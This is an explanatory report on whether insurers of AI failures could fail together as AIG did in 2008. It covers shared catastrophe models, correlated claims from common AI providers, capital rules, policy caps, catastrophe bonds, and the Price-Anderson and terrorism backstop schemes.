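Insurers that have no contracts with one another can still fail together if they have all made the same mistake. Heinrich and colleagues built a simulation, funded by the insurer MS Amlin, to see how much this matters.

Catastrophe insurance has caused concern because three companies supply nearly all the models that estimate losses from storms and earthquakes. In a survey of insurers in Bermuda, the share that relied on a single model rose from 39 percent in 2011 to 59 percent in 2017.

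The simulated world has 20,000 properties in four regions. Occasionally a catastrophe strikes one region and destroys 25% to 100% of the insured value there. Insurers use a risk model to decide how many policies their capital can support. They can also buy reinsurance or issue catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. New firms enter the market, and firms that can't pay their claims go bankrupt.

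Every risk model in the simulation underestimates the danger in one region by a factor of two and overestimates it in the other three. In the first version, all insurers use the same model, so they all underestimate the same region. In the others, they are divided among two, three or four models that each underestimate a different region. Heinrich and colleagues ran each version 400 times, for 4,000 simulated months, with the same catastrophes.

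The table shows how often a wave of bankruptcies included more than 10 percent of all firms. Insurers held the capital their model required in the "single capital" columns and twice that amount in the "double capital" columns.

| Risk models in use | Double capital, with reinsurance | Double capital, no reinsurance | Single capital, with reinsurance | Single capital, no reinsurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
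| 1 | 4,212 | 4,385 | 22,486 | 21,928 |
| 2 | 3,013 | 2,453 | 16,137 | 12,699 |
| 3 | 1,981 | 1,686 | 12,419 | 7,952 |
| 4 | 1,561 | 1,229 | 10,323 | 5,441 |

With double capital and reinsurance, using four models instead of one cut the number of large failures by 63 percent, from about ten per run to about four. The total number of bankruptcy events barely changed, so using more models mainly made firms less likely to fail at the same time. It also left the market with more insurers (about 68 instead of 52) and fewer uninsured properties.

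Reinsurance slightly reduced the number of large failures when all insurers used the same model and held double capital, but increased it when they used several models. This was because a failed reinsurer could cause firms that had judged their own risks well to fail too. With four models and single capital, reinsurance nearly doubled the number of large failures.

Extra capital prevented even more large failures than diversity of models did. Insurers that all shared one flawed model had 4,212 large failures, while insurers with four different models but half as much capital had 10,323.

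Heinrich and colleagues describe their results as coming from "an entirely hypothetical world," and they didn't fit the simulation to real market data. Diversity also helped partly because they gave each model a different blind spot and made all the models equally good. Real models might all share the same blind spot, in which case using four of them would help much less.

AI insurers could easily all make the same mistakes. They have few claims to learn from, so they will probably study the same public incidents, use the same tests and rely on the same certification standards. Trout and colleagues want the industry to share more of this work, including through a common database of incidents, which should improve every insurer's estimates. But if insurers also accept the same certificate as proof that a customer is safe, a gap in the standard will leave them all exposed to the same risk.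 AIG and its competitors relied on the rating agencies in much the same way.

### What if insurers stop selling cover?

An insurer that survives a disaster can still harm other firms by refusing to cover them afterwards, as insurers did soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US insurance contracts normally covered terrorism, according to GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2001). Afterwards, insurers and reinsurers said they didn't know what to charge for this cover. About 70 percent of the annual reinsurance contracts in force on the day of the attacks were due to expire on 1 January 2002, the Congressional Research Service (2002) reported, so reinsurers could change the terms of most contracts in less than four months.

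In testimony to Congress in February 2002, GAO said that terrorism cover was disappearing, particularly for large businesses and those that looked like targets. Reinsurers were withdrawing fastest. Companies that sold policies directly to businesses moved more slowly because some states didn't let them exclude terrorism from workers' compensation or fire cover. StrategicRisk's *Many large US businesses will have no cover for terrorism risks* reported that New York and California had not agreed to terrorism exclusions. An insurer there could lose its reinsurance and still owe its customers the cover, leaving it with more risk than it planned to keep.

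GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2004) concluded that terrorism cover had "largely disappeared" after the September 11 attacks. Congress had responded in late 2002 with a law that capped insurers' losses.

The damage from the insurers' withdrawal is harder to estimate. Trout and colleagues put the total US cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in today's money. Deaths account for $14 billion and property for $42 billion. The remaining $94 billion, or 63 percent, is mostly lost economic activity, and they blame most of that on fear. They add that some borrowers could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, which grounded aircraft and stopped construction projects, but they don't estimate this effect separately. GAO said in early 2002 that the economic effects were still unclear because insurers were withdrawing gradually.

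Insurers could probably withdraw from AI faster. After the 2001 attacks they had to draft exclusions and get state regulators to accept them. Many insurers already have approved AI exclusions ready for the next renewal. Cover can vanish within days when contracts allow it. On 5 March 2026, according to CSIS, insurers withdrew war-risk cover for ships in the Strait of Hormuz, which made the passage too risky for shipowners to afford. (Iran was also attacking ships there, so the lack of insurance wasn't the only deterrent.)

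On the other hand, AI may depend less on insurance than aviation or construction does. An airline can't fly without cover, and a property developer often can't borrow without it, but companies have rapidly adopted AI under policies that never mention it. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI for fear of errors. This suggests that some would stop using AI for certain tasks if they lost their cover, but it doesn't show that AI adoption as a whole would freeze.

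### Could claims and investment losses arrive together?

AIG lost money on its swaps and its investments at the same time because both depended on US housing. An insurer that covers AI failures and also invests in AI companies or data centers could similarly lose money on both its policies and its investments after an AI disaster.

US insurers hold many assets that might qualify. S&P Global (2026) reported that common shares made up 16.2 percent of property and casualty insurers' total assets, the highest level in four years, after the stock market rose. Trout and colleagues say that the leading AI-related companies have produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since the launch of ChatGPT, so an insurer with an ordinary portfolio of US shares is heavily exposed to AI, even if unintentionally.

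Insurers also own more debt that rarely trades. Private placements, which borrowers sell directly to a few investors, rose from 18.3 percent of insurers' bonds in 2021 to 23.4 percent in 2025, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure*. Some of this debt pays for data centers, and state regulators are reviewing whether its credit ratings are reliable.

Estimates of life insurers' private credit holdings depend on how the debt is defined. Bloomberg's *US Life Insurers Held $807 Billion of Highly Illiquid Credit* (2026) cites a Moody's study that found highly illiquid credit made up 20 percent of a $4 trillion portfolio. ICLE's *Private Credit and Life-Insurer Solvency* uses a narrower definition and puts private credit at about 6 percent of all $9.9 trillion in general-account assets, or roughly $590 billion, which ICLE calls material but modest. Neither estimate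 shows how much of the debt is tied to AI.

An insurer may not know its total exposure to a single AI company. *Insurance Themes* (2026), by Voya, an asset manager that serves insurers, warns that one insurer could hold Meta's shares, its bonds, and debt that finances its data centers and chips in four separate portfolios. If the insurer also covered businesses that use Meta's models, those policies would be a fifth exposure, held in another department.

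AI shares can fall sharply without an AI accident. Beinsure's *Global AI stocks plunge as inflation and debt concerns hit tech markets* (2026) attributed heavy losses in October to higher borrowing costs, slower revenue growth and competition from Chinese chips.

A hypothetical property and casualty insurer has $100 of assets and $35 of capital. Its assets include $16.20 in shares, the industry average, and $5 in data-center debt. The table compares a 12 percent fall in share prices with a much worse crash, first without AI claims and then with $15 of them. All the figures except the shareholding are assumptions.

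| | Shares fall 12 percent | Shares fall 50 percent, data-center debt falls 40 percent | The same crash, plus AI claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on shares | $1.90 | $8.10 | $8.10 |
| Loss on data-center debt | None | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| AI claims | None | None | $15.00 |
| Total | $1.90 | $10.10 | $25.10 |
| Share of capital lost | 6 percent | 29 percent | 72 percent |

The insurer could easily absorb the 12 percent fall, and it could survive either the crash or the claims alone. The crash and the claims together would take nearly three-quarters of its capital, and regulators might step in. Other insurers would have lost money on the same shares, so they would be poorly placed to take over its customers or lend to it.

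Rosanes (2026), in *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates*, reported that up to half the value of the largest data center campuses may be uninsured. If a fire destroyed one, an insurer that had lent money against it could also lose money on the loan because of damage that no insurer covered.

An ordinary insurer would still be better placed than AIG was. It doesn't depend on one-month funding the way AIG's securities lending did, so it can usually wait for prices to recover.

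### The case against the comparison

An AI insurer today has very little in common with AIG in 2008. Specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and many exclude failures that start with the provider of the underlying model. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the combined losses when one AI provider's failure affects many insurers' customers. By mid-2026, two of the best-known specialist sellers had been in business for less than two policy years. Claims normally arrive slowly, and customers can't demand collateral when a model's reputation declines.

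Silent coverage is the main weakness in this argument, because the low limits on specialist policies don't apply to it. But large insurers with many other lines of business provide most of it. They could suffer a bad year without failing, and they are already adding exclusions.

For the worst disasters, the comparison with AIG hardly matters. If an AI-assisted pandemic cost $5 trillion and insurers failed to pay $50 billion they owed, the unpaid claims would be 1 percent of the harm. Preventing the pandemic would be worth far more than saving the insurers. The comparison matters more for a disaster that costs around $100 billion. If insurers had promised to pay half of that and could pay only $25 billion, companies that believed they were insured would bear the other $25 billion, a quarter of the total loss.

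### When would the danger become real?

The danger depends heavily on policy limits, which Trout and colleagues hope will reach billions of dollars by 2030. The table shows how many policies an insurer would have to pay in full to match two of AIG's 2008 figures, at today's highest limit and at a limit of $2 billion.

| AIG in 2008 | Amount | Policies with a $50 million limit | Policies with a $2 billion limit |
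|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue collateral on CDO swaps at the time of the rescue | $11.4 billion | 228 | 6 |
| CDO debt covered at the end of 2007 | $78 billion | 1,560 | 39 |

At today's policy limits, a specialist insurer would owe as much as AIG did that week only if hundreds of customers suffered the maximum loss at once. With $2 billion limits, six customers would be enough, and all six could easily use the same AI provider.

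To spread losses as AIG did, an AI insurer would have to owe large sums under contracts that forced it to pay before a regulator could organize an orderly response. Lawsuits totaling $11.4 billion wouldn't start a panic if they were spread over a decade. Parametric cover that pays within days would force payment that early, as would a contract that lets customers or reinsurers demand collateral after a downgrade. The danger would be greater if the customers were banks that had reduced their own capital because they trusted the insurer to pay.

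An AI insurer could probably do serious harm to the financial system once it might owe tens of billions of dollars within a few weeks, mostly to banks or to AI developers that thousands of businesses rely on. No AI liability insurer is close to that point. Default protection on data-center loans already has banks as customers and exposes insurers to a single industry. But the $10 billion that Barclays wanted to cover is about an eighth of AIG's CDO position, and the insurers would owe nothing until a borrower defaulted.

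## What capital and contract terms would an AI insurer need?

An insurer in the European Union must hold enough capital to get through all but the worst year in 200. *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, a page from the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, gives the rule, which is Article 101 of the Solvency II law. Capital must cover the insurer's unexpected losses over one year with 99.5 percent confidence. These losses include claims on policies it has sold or expects to sell in the next 12 months, falls in the value of its investments, and money that reinsurers and others fail to pay it.

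Many European insurers use a standard formula to calculate how much capital they need. They estimate how much they could lose from each type of risk, then combine the amounts using the correlations in *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009). Suppose an insurer could lose $400 million on claims and $300 million on investments, and the correlation is 0.25. It needs √(400² + 300² + 2 × 0.25 × 400 × 300), or about $557 million, in capital. If the two losses had the same cause and always came together, it would need $700 million.

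The rule covers "all quantifiable risks," which in principle includes AI risks. But Ganado's *Solvency Capital Requirement Calculation*, a law firm's summary of EIOPA guidance, points out that a formula built for a typical insurer can miss a risk that matters a great deal to an unusual one. An insurer specializing in AI would need its own estimate of how correlated its customers' losses are, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

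### The US formula

US state regulators use their capital formula to find weak insurers early, not to tell sound ones how much to hold. In *Risk-Based Capital*, the regulators' national association (NAIC) explains that an insurer adds up its main risks, allows for diversification, and compares its capital with the result. Regulators don't intervene if the ratio is at least 300 percent, and they must take over the insurer if it is below 70 percent.

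An insurer that barely avoids intervention may not be very safe. The American Academy of Actuaries told regulators in March 2026 that insurers with a risk-based capital ratio of 300 percent had an estimated chance above 20 percent of becoming financially impaired within the first two years, according to NAIC's *Joint Meeting of the Property and Casualty Risk-Based Capital (E) Working Group* (2026). At 700 percent, the chance was below 5 percent. These estimates are rough because small companies with volatile ratios influenced them. The median property and casualty insurer had a ratio of 1,183 percent in 2025.

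NAIC's *Risk-Based Capital Preamble* explains that the risk-based capital formula gives credit for diversification because problems in every category are unlikely to occur at once. In June 2026, regulators raised the limit on the credit for spreading business over many lines. An insurer can now reduce its capital charge by up to 45 percent for new premiums and 65 percent for unpaid past claims, up from 30 percent for both. The American Academy of Actuaries found that current data support the change, but those data contain almost no AI losses. One model failure could cause claims under cyber, professional and general liability policies at the same time.

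Property and casualty insurers also need capital for catastrophes, based on the worst year in 100. This requirement covers only earthquakes, hurricanes and, since 2026, wildfires. Regulators combine the amounts by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, so a $300 million earthquake loss and a $400 million hurricane loss require $500 million. That makes sense for earthquakes and hurricanes because they are unrelated.

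NAIC's *RBC Proposal Form* (2026) sets a capital charge for the chance that reinsurers won't pay their share of an insurer's hurricane losses. The charge is 1.8 percent of what they would owe, so an insurer with $1 billion of reinsurance would need $18 million of capital for this risk. The same percentage would be much too low for AI if the reinsurers had also covered customers of the AI provider that failed.

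AI disasters are not on the list. The preamble requires regulators to include emerging risks by the time they become material, but adding AI disasters could take years. Regulators received a recommendation to consider wildfires in March 2021 and adopted the wildfire charge in March 2026, after testing models from four companies. Unlike wildfires, which have a long history of insured losses, AI disasters have none.

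### A thousand policies, with and without shared providers

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 AI policies, each with a $25 million limit and a 1 percent chance per year of a claim for the full amount. The insurer would expect ten claims a year, costing $250 million in total.

If the claims are independent, there is a 0.7 percent chance of more than 18 claims and a 0.3 percent chance of more than 19. The insurer would therefore need enough money for 19 claims, or $475 million, to cover a one-in-200 year.

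Now suppose 800 of the customers depend on three AI providers, with about 267 customers each, and have claims only when their provider fails. Each provider has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. Every policy still has a 1 percent chance of a claim, so expected claims are still $250 million. The worst years look very different:

- The chance that at least one provider fails is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97 percent. This is about once in 34 years, so a one-in-200 year includes a provider failure.
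- One failure produces about 267 claims of $25 million, or $6.67 billion.
- The other 200 policies can also have claims that year. Allowing for three of them adds $75 million.
- The total is about $6.7 billion. The chance of a larger loss is about 0.45 percent, just inside the limit of 0.5 percent.

Premiums have to pay for this capital as well as claims. The table assumes investors want an extra 10 percent a year for putting their money at risk, and it excludes expenses.

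| | Independent claims | Shared providers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $250 million | $250 million |
| Claims in a one-in-200 year | $475 million | $6.74 billion |
| Capital needed beyond expected claims | $225 million | $6.49 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $22.5 million | $649 million |
| Premium per policy | $272,500 | $899,000 |

The shared providers more than triple the premium, although no customer has become any riskier.

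Selling more policies doesn't help much either when customers share providers. Doubling the business to 2,000 policies lowers the capital needed per policy from $225,000 to $150,000 if claims are independent, but leaves it at about $6.5 million if 80 percent of customers share three providers.

The insurer probably would not see the danger in its own records, because it has a 74 percent chance of going ten years without a provider failure.

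The one-in-200 standard also doesn't require an insurer to hold money for rarer losses, however large they are. If each provider's chance of failing were 0.15 percent instead of 1 percent, the chance that any of the three fails would be just under 0.5 percent, and the standard would no longer cover provider failures. The money needed would drop from $6.7 billion to $200 million, although a failure would still cost $6.7 billion. A one-in-100 test, like the US one for hurricanes, would leave out provider failures even if they were twice as likely.

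AIG's model put the chance of any loss on a typical CDO swap at 0.15 percent. Anyone who trusted that estimate could have concluded that the swaps needed no capital against defaults, even under today's European rule. That rule also counts falls in market value, so a supervisor might still have objected. Capital rules based on probability are only as reliable as the estimate of how likely a rare event is, and for AI that estimate is mostly guesswork. Other safeguards should therefore limit how much an insurer can lose if the estimate is wrong.

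### Paying less when a provider fails

An insurer can cap its total payout for one event. AIG had no such cap, and its CDO swaps, which all depended on US property, covered an amount equal to 81 percent of its capital.

Existing limits on concentration would restrict few AI risks. NAIC's *Capital and Surplus Requirements on Risks* (2024) lists California among the states that limit an insurer's exposure to one risk to 10 percent of its capital. An insurer with $250 million of capital could comply while selling any number of $25 million policies to customers of the same AI provider. Regulators could treat each provider as a single risk, but then the 10 percent limit would be far too strict. The insurer in the example has $6.67 billion of exposure to each provider, so it would need $67 billion of capital.

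The insurer could also exclude provider failures completely. Trout and colleagues recommend this for now because they consider such losses uninsurable. The table shows what each choice would do in the example with three shared providers.

| Policy terms | Claims in a one-in-200 year | Total premiums | Losses left with customers if one provider fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover | $6.74 billion | $899 million | None |
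| $1 billion cap per provider failure | $1.08 billion | $180 million | $5.67 billion |
| Provider failures excluded | $150 million | $60 million | $6.67 billion |

A cap or exclusion protects the insurer by leaving losses with its customers. With the cap, each of the failed provider's 267 customers would get about $3.75 million on a loss of $25 million. That is a poor result, but one they could have foreseen from the contract.

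A cap is better than an exclusion for most purposes. It gives customers some money quickly, and the insurer has less reason to argue over whether the provider or the customer's own software caused the error. However, the contract needs to define an event clearly. If a provider withdraws a faulty update and releases another faulty version two days later, customers could reasonably claim two failures and therefore two caps. Trout and colleagues suggest that contracts specify what links several claims into one event.

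Customers could reduce the insurer's risk without giving up any cover by using a wider range of providers. If the 800 customers were spread equally across ten providers, each with the same 1 percent chance of failure, the one-in-200 figure would fall from $6.7 billion to $2.15 billion. Leung and colleagues note that this works only if the alternatives are real. It would achieve little if all ten providers used the same cloud company or had copied the same flaw.

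### Setting money aside before trouble starts

AIG's contracts let customers demand more collateral after a downgrade, when AIG was least able to provide it. A safer contract would fix the amount of collateral on the first day.

Suppose an AI developer buys $1 billion of cover. Under one contract, the insurer provides no collateral at first but must hand over $500 million within two days if its credit rating is downgraded. Under another, it puts $200 million in a trust when the policy starts and never has to add to it. The downgrade clause promises more collateral, but it could bankrupt the insurer, and the $500 million would come out of money that its other customers are relying on. The trust can't cause a run. It also makes the insurer bear a cost as soon as it takes on the risk, which AIG's swap unit didn't have to do.

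A trust for one AI developer weakens the claims of the insurer's other customers. If the insurer fails with $1 billion, including $200 million in the trust, the developer gets the $200 million and then competes with the other customers for the remaining $800 million. A regulator could avoid this by requiring one trust for all the insurer's AI policyholders.

### A separate company with dull investments

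AIG guaranteed its swap unit's debts, so losses on the swaps threatened the whole group. An insurance group could instead sell AI policies through a separate company with its own capital and no guarantee from its parent. If that company had $1 billion and owed $6.7 billion, its AI customers would get about 15 cents on the dollar, but the group's life and home insurance customers would lose nothing. US law kept the bond insurers separate from other insurers for much the same reason.

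The separation must also cover cash and investments. AIG's life insurers were separate companies, yet a single AIG affiliate invested the cash from their securities lending, and the insurers lost money together. A separate AI insurer would need its own investments and a strict limit on lending to its affiliates.

Legal separation makes AI cover more expensive, because the company can't count on its parent's capital. It also doesn't protect AI customers if the separate company is too small. Leung and colleagues expect some industries to set up captives or risk retention groups, which are liability insurers owned by the firms they cover. These have a mixed record. According to NAIC figures, 16 of the 249 US risk retention groups (6.4 percent) had results weak enough to trigger one of the regulators' warning levels in 2025, compared with 1.1 percent of other property and casualty insurers.

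AIG's other mistake was to invest in the same housing market that its swaps depended on. Suppose the insurer in the example keeps 30 percent of its $6.5 billion of capital in AI-related shares, and the failure of a major provider halves their price. The insurer loses almost $1 billion before it pays any claims. A limit on such shares would prevent most of this loss, as would a rule that the money behind AI policies stay in short-term government debt. Either rule would be one of the cheaper safeguards, since the insurer would give up only some investment income. Deciding which investments count as AI-related is harder, because an ordinary index fund now holds a lot of shares in AI companies.

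### What should insurers report?

In its 2006 annual report, AIG disclosed the total size of its swaps but not what they covered. AI insurers could repeat this mistake by reporting only premiums and policy limits. The three insurers below each have $3 billion of AI policies.

| Limits on policies that depend on | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 | Insurer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | $1.0 billion | $2.7 billion | $2.4 billion |
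| Provider B | $1.0 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Provider C | $1.0 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Total | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |

The totals are identical, but a failure at provider A could cost the second insurer almost three times as much as it would cost the first. A regulator who added up the top row would also see that the three insurers have a combined $6.1 billion of exposure to one company.

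Trout and colleagues want US regulators to collect data on AI cover, such as the number of policies, premiums and the share of premiums paid out in claims. Regulators couldn't use these figures to tell the three insurers apart. Trout and colleagues also recommend that Lloyd's track AI exposure across its market, which would be more useful if the data named the AI provider. Many customers don't know which model is inside the software they buy, so insurers would need help from software companies or the providers. Trout and colleagues suggest partnerships in which providers help insurers track customers' use of AI.

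Reporting would have given outsiders a much earlier chance to disagree with AIG's judgment of its swaps. Reporting alone would not have saved AIG, since AIG had a list of its swaps and still misjudged them.

### Practicing for a disaster

Regulators can also describe a disaster and ask every insurer what it would owe. Trout and colleagues propose that Lloyd's, the US Federal Insurance Office and the UK's insurance supervisor commission such scenarios for AI.

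A good scenario would combine several problems, because AIG never checked whether its swap and securities lending businesses might need the same cash in the same week. For example, a faulty update at the largest provider might go unnoticed for ten days while AI agents make thousands of bad payments. AI-related shares might then fall 40 percent, and rating agencies might downgrade several insurers. Each insurer would report how much it would owe, how soon, and what it would sell to raise the money.

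The main advantage of a scenario is that nobody has to agree on its probability. An insurer that would owe $6.7 billion and has $500 million is in danger whether a provider failure is a one-in-50 or a one-in-500 event. But insurers may prepare only for the disaster they expect to see in the test, so regulators should change the scenario from year to year and occasionally ask insurers to describe what would bankrupt them.

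US regulators could start by having insurers report, for information only, their estimated loss from a failure at each major AI provider. They could do this years before anyone has a model good enough to set a capital charge. Regulators did the same for wildfires, collecting insurers' loss estimates before introducing a charge. Insurers also report estimated losses for the worst year in 250 and in 500, although only the one-in-100 figure affects their capital.

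### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond goes furthest in setting money aside early, because investors hand over the entire payout before the policy starts. A guest commentary, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), proposes such bonds for AI developers:

- The developer sets up a separate company, which sells bonds to investors and keeps their money in safe assets that it can sell quickly.
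- The developer pays the investors interest, which works like an insurance premium.
- If a defined AI disaster occurs, the company releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose it.
- If no disaster occurs before the bond ends, the investors get their money back.

This would prevent several of AIG's problems. The company can't promise the same dollar to several customers, and investors can't ask for their money back early. A downgrade of the developer doesn't trigger a collateral call because the money is already there.

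Full funding is expensive, though. An ordinary insurer can back $25 billion of policy limits with much less capital, as long as the policies are unlikely to pay out together. A catastrophe bond needs a dollar for every dollar of cover. The commentary's guess is that investors would lose an average of 2 percent a year on an AI bond and would want four to six times that amount on top. The yearly cost would therefore be 10 percent (2 + 4 × 2) to 14 percent (2 + 6 × 2) of the cover. By comparison, AIG charged about 0.12 percent for its CDO swaps.

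At these prices the market would start small. AI Frontiers assumes that five large developers would each pay $10 million a year, which would support $350 million to $500 million of bonds. Covering one provider failure in the example would take $6.7 billion of bonds and cost $670 million to $940 million a year. According to the commentary, regulation and growing confidence could eventually expand the market to between $3 billion and $5 billion.

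Investors normally like catastrophe bonds because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. An AI disaster would probably push down AI shares, so investors would lose on the bond just as their other investments fell. Coval, Jurek and Stafford found that investors in senior tranches linked to corporate debt had not charged enough for the risk of losing money at such times. Buyers of AI bonds might not repeat the mistake, which is another reason to expect them to demand a high return. The commentary suggests that these buyers could protect themselves by betting against technology shares.

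The bond also needs a trigger, a precise rule for when it pays. A trigger is relatively easy to write for a hurricane, which starts independently of any insurer or customer and has a measurable wind speed. Leung and colleagues point out that a bad model update has no obvious scale of severity.

| Trigger | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Damages awarded by a court | Matches the harm closely | Victims and investors could wait years |
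| A measurable technical event | Pays quickly | May not match the losses |
| Total AI losses across the industry | Avoids arguments over which developer was responsible | Careful and careless developers trigger the same payout |

A bond's payment trigger should track harm and be outside the developer's control. If a bond paid $400 million when a provider's model was offline for 24 hours, it would pay in full for a harmless outage over a holiday weekend but pay nothing if the model stayed online and gave dangerous advice for three weeks. And if a developer collected the money whenever it withdrew a model, it might withdraw one to get paid. The commentary's best suggestion is to combine triggers, so that a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court ruling releases it.

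The proposal also ties each developer's interest rate to an independent safety index, which it compares to a credit rating. This could reward careful developers, but an index that scores each developer separately could miss a danger they share, as the ratings on AIG's mortgage securities did.

According to the commentary, a lack of buyers would suggest that AI disasters are more likely than developers or regulators think. But it might only mean that investors didn't trust the trigger. *The market for catastrophe risk* found that insurers buy little reinsurance against the largest natural disasters, even though in theory it should be the most valuable kind. It considered eight explanations and found limits on the supply of capital the most convincing.

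### Why insurers might refuse to pool extreme risks

The world's insurers and investors might have enough money to cover a risk and still not cover it. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2009), in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, show that this can happen when extreme losses are fairly common and insurers have limited liability, meaning their owners can't lose more than they invested. Insurers may then rationally refuse to cover a catastrophic risk or share it through reinsurance, even though everyone would be safer if enough of them took part.

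In an example much cruder than their model, each of 20 insurers has $10 million of capital and an independent 1 percent chance of a $100 million loss. The insurers can agree to split their losses equally.

| Insurers in the pool | Each one's share of a loss | Chance that each insurer fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 1 percent |
| 2 | $50 million | 2 percent |
| 5 | $20 million | 4.9 percent |
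| 20 | $5 million | 0.1 percent |

When two insurers pool their risks, each doubles its chance of failing, because either loss ruins both. A pool of five is even riskier. If all 20 insurers join, each can survive two losses in the same year, and the risk of failure almost disappears. But no insurer wants to join a pool of two or five in the hope that it will grow.

Ibragimov and colleagues see a possible role for a central agency that gets all insurers to join the pool at once. This could help with AI risks that are separate, such as failures of unrelated systems in different industries. It would help much less with the risk of a provider failure. If all 20 insurers covered customers of the same provider, each would owe $100 million in the same year, with or without the pool.

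### Would enough capital make AI cover unaffordable?

Many companies would refuse to pay $899,000 a year for $25 million of cover if they thought the chance of a claim was 1 percent. A company that could survive the loss might prefer to save the money. Leung and colleagues expect this to prevent private insurance of provider failures, because a premium high enough to cover the worst case would be more than customers would plausibly pay. If regulators insisted on full capital, some insurers would leave the market and some businesses would have no cover.

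Cheaper cover might be almost worthless. Suppose the insurer whose customers share providers treats its claims as independent. It holds $475 million, including premiums, and charges $272,500 per policy. In about 97 years out of 100, no provider fails and it can almost certainly pay every claim. When one fails, it owes $6.67 billion and can pay about 7 cents on the dollar. A customer who depends on that provider gets $1.8 million instead of $25 million. A customer's provider fails in 1 percent of years, so the customer pays $272,500 a year for an average benefit of about $18,000.

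The insurer could make this offer in good faith and still drive out a competitor that charged $899,000 and would actually pay.

Customers who understood the problem might reject the cheap policy. *Catastrophe insurance equilibrium with correlated claims* (2015) models buyers who know that their claims will arrive together. When prices are low, a higher price can make these buyers want more insurance, presumably because it leaves the insurer with more money to pay them. The market can also fail and not recover. AI insurance could have the opposite problem for a while, because customers can't see how many other policies depend on their provider and may keep buying cover that won't pay.

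Requiring insurers to hold capital for the full amount they promise seems right, but regulators don't have to make them promise $25 million for every kind of failure. In the example, an insurer that capped its payouts at $1 billion for each provider failure would need about a sixth as much capital and could charge a fifth as much in total. Its customers would still bear most of the loss from such a failure, but they would know this when deciding whether to pay for a backup provider.

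## Who should pay for AI losses beyond private capacity?

In September 2008 the US government guaranteed AIG's debts without having planned to. AIG had paid nothing for the protection in advance, no law specified who should bear the first losses, and officials had about a day to settle the terms. They charged AIG heavily afterwards, but the banks that had bought its swaps gave up nothing. Trout and colleagues point out that a government can't credibly promise to stay out of the next disaster, so it already insures very large AI losses for free. A government that sets the terms beforehand can decide who pays first and ask for money or safety measures in return.

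### How reactor owners share the cost of an accident

Most proposals for AI borrow from the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because companies would not build nuclear reactors while they faced huge claims that nobody would insure. At first, private insurers covered $60 million per accident, the federal government covered the next $500 million, and the industry owed nothing beyond that.

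The scheme now works differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that licenses US reactors, give the current amounts:

- The plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million. A pool of ordinary insurers sells this cover for an average of about $1.1 million a year at a site with one reactor.
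- The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the next $15 billion, up to about $158 million per reactor.
- A surcharge of 5 percent can add about $7.9 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16.3 billion.
- Congress decides whether to pay for anything above that.

After a $5 billion accident, insurance would pay $500 million and reactor owners would owe the other $4.5 billion, about $47 million per reactor. An owner whose plant had run perfectly would owe as much per reactor as the owner of the plant that failed.

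Nobody has set aside the $15 billion. Reactor owners pay only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor per year. The whole industry would pay at most $2.3 billion a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The yearly limit protects owners from the kind of sudden demand for cash that ruined AIG, but victims may have to wait for compensation.

The federal government backed these layers in 1957, but for large reactors it is now misleading to describe it as doing so, as CSIS and Trout and colleagues both do. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report drafted for the NRC to send to Congress, explains how the federal layer disappeared. In 1975 Congress made each reactor owner liable for up to $5 million after an accident anywhere in the country. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, these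 commitments totaled $400 million. Private insurance had grown to $160 million, so the two reached the old limit of $560 million and left nothing for the government to cover. Congress has promised to consider further help after a larger disaster, but no law specifies how much it would pay or where the money would come from.

The government earns very little from the scheme. Its indemnity fee can be as low as $100 per reactor per year, according to the NRC. Trout and colleagues report that the scheme has brought in slightly more than it has cost, but that comparison leaves out the value of the liability cap. Once claims pass $16.3 billion, reactor owners owe nothing more, and victims bear the rest unless Congress acts. Critics call the cap a subsidy. Supporters answer that victims get a reliable source of money, possibly sooner than through ordinary lawsuits.

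The scheme has worked well for small accidents. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers opened a claims office within 24 hours of the governor's evacuation advice and advanced living expenses to families who had left. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No US accident has reached the second layer.

The 2011 Fukushima disaster suggests what might happen when damage exceeds a liability limit. The Congressional Research Service puts the damage to the public at more than $90 billion, and calculates that liability for a similar three-reactor accident in the US would be capped at $47.8 billion. Japan's government had to improvise, much as US officials had with AIG. Two months after the accident, the plant's owner accepted state support and agreed not to limit its payments to victims. A new state-backed institution drew on contributions from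 other nuclear companies and about $60 billion of special government bonds.

### Two schemes for terrorism

The US terrorism insurance programme dates from 2002, when insurers were withdrawing cover after the September 11 attacks. An insurer pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines of business. Under the terms Congress set in 2019, the government pays 80 percent of losses above the deductible if the Treasury secretary has certified the attack as terrorism and the industry's losses exceed $200 million. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $700 million of claims would pay the first $200 million and $100 million of the remaining $500 million. The government would pay the other $400 million.

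The Treasury charges insurers nothing in advance for this coverage, but it can recover money later through surcharges on policyholders. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made the people it protects less careful.

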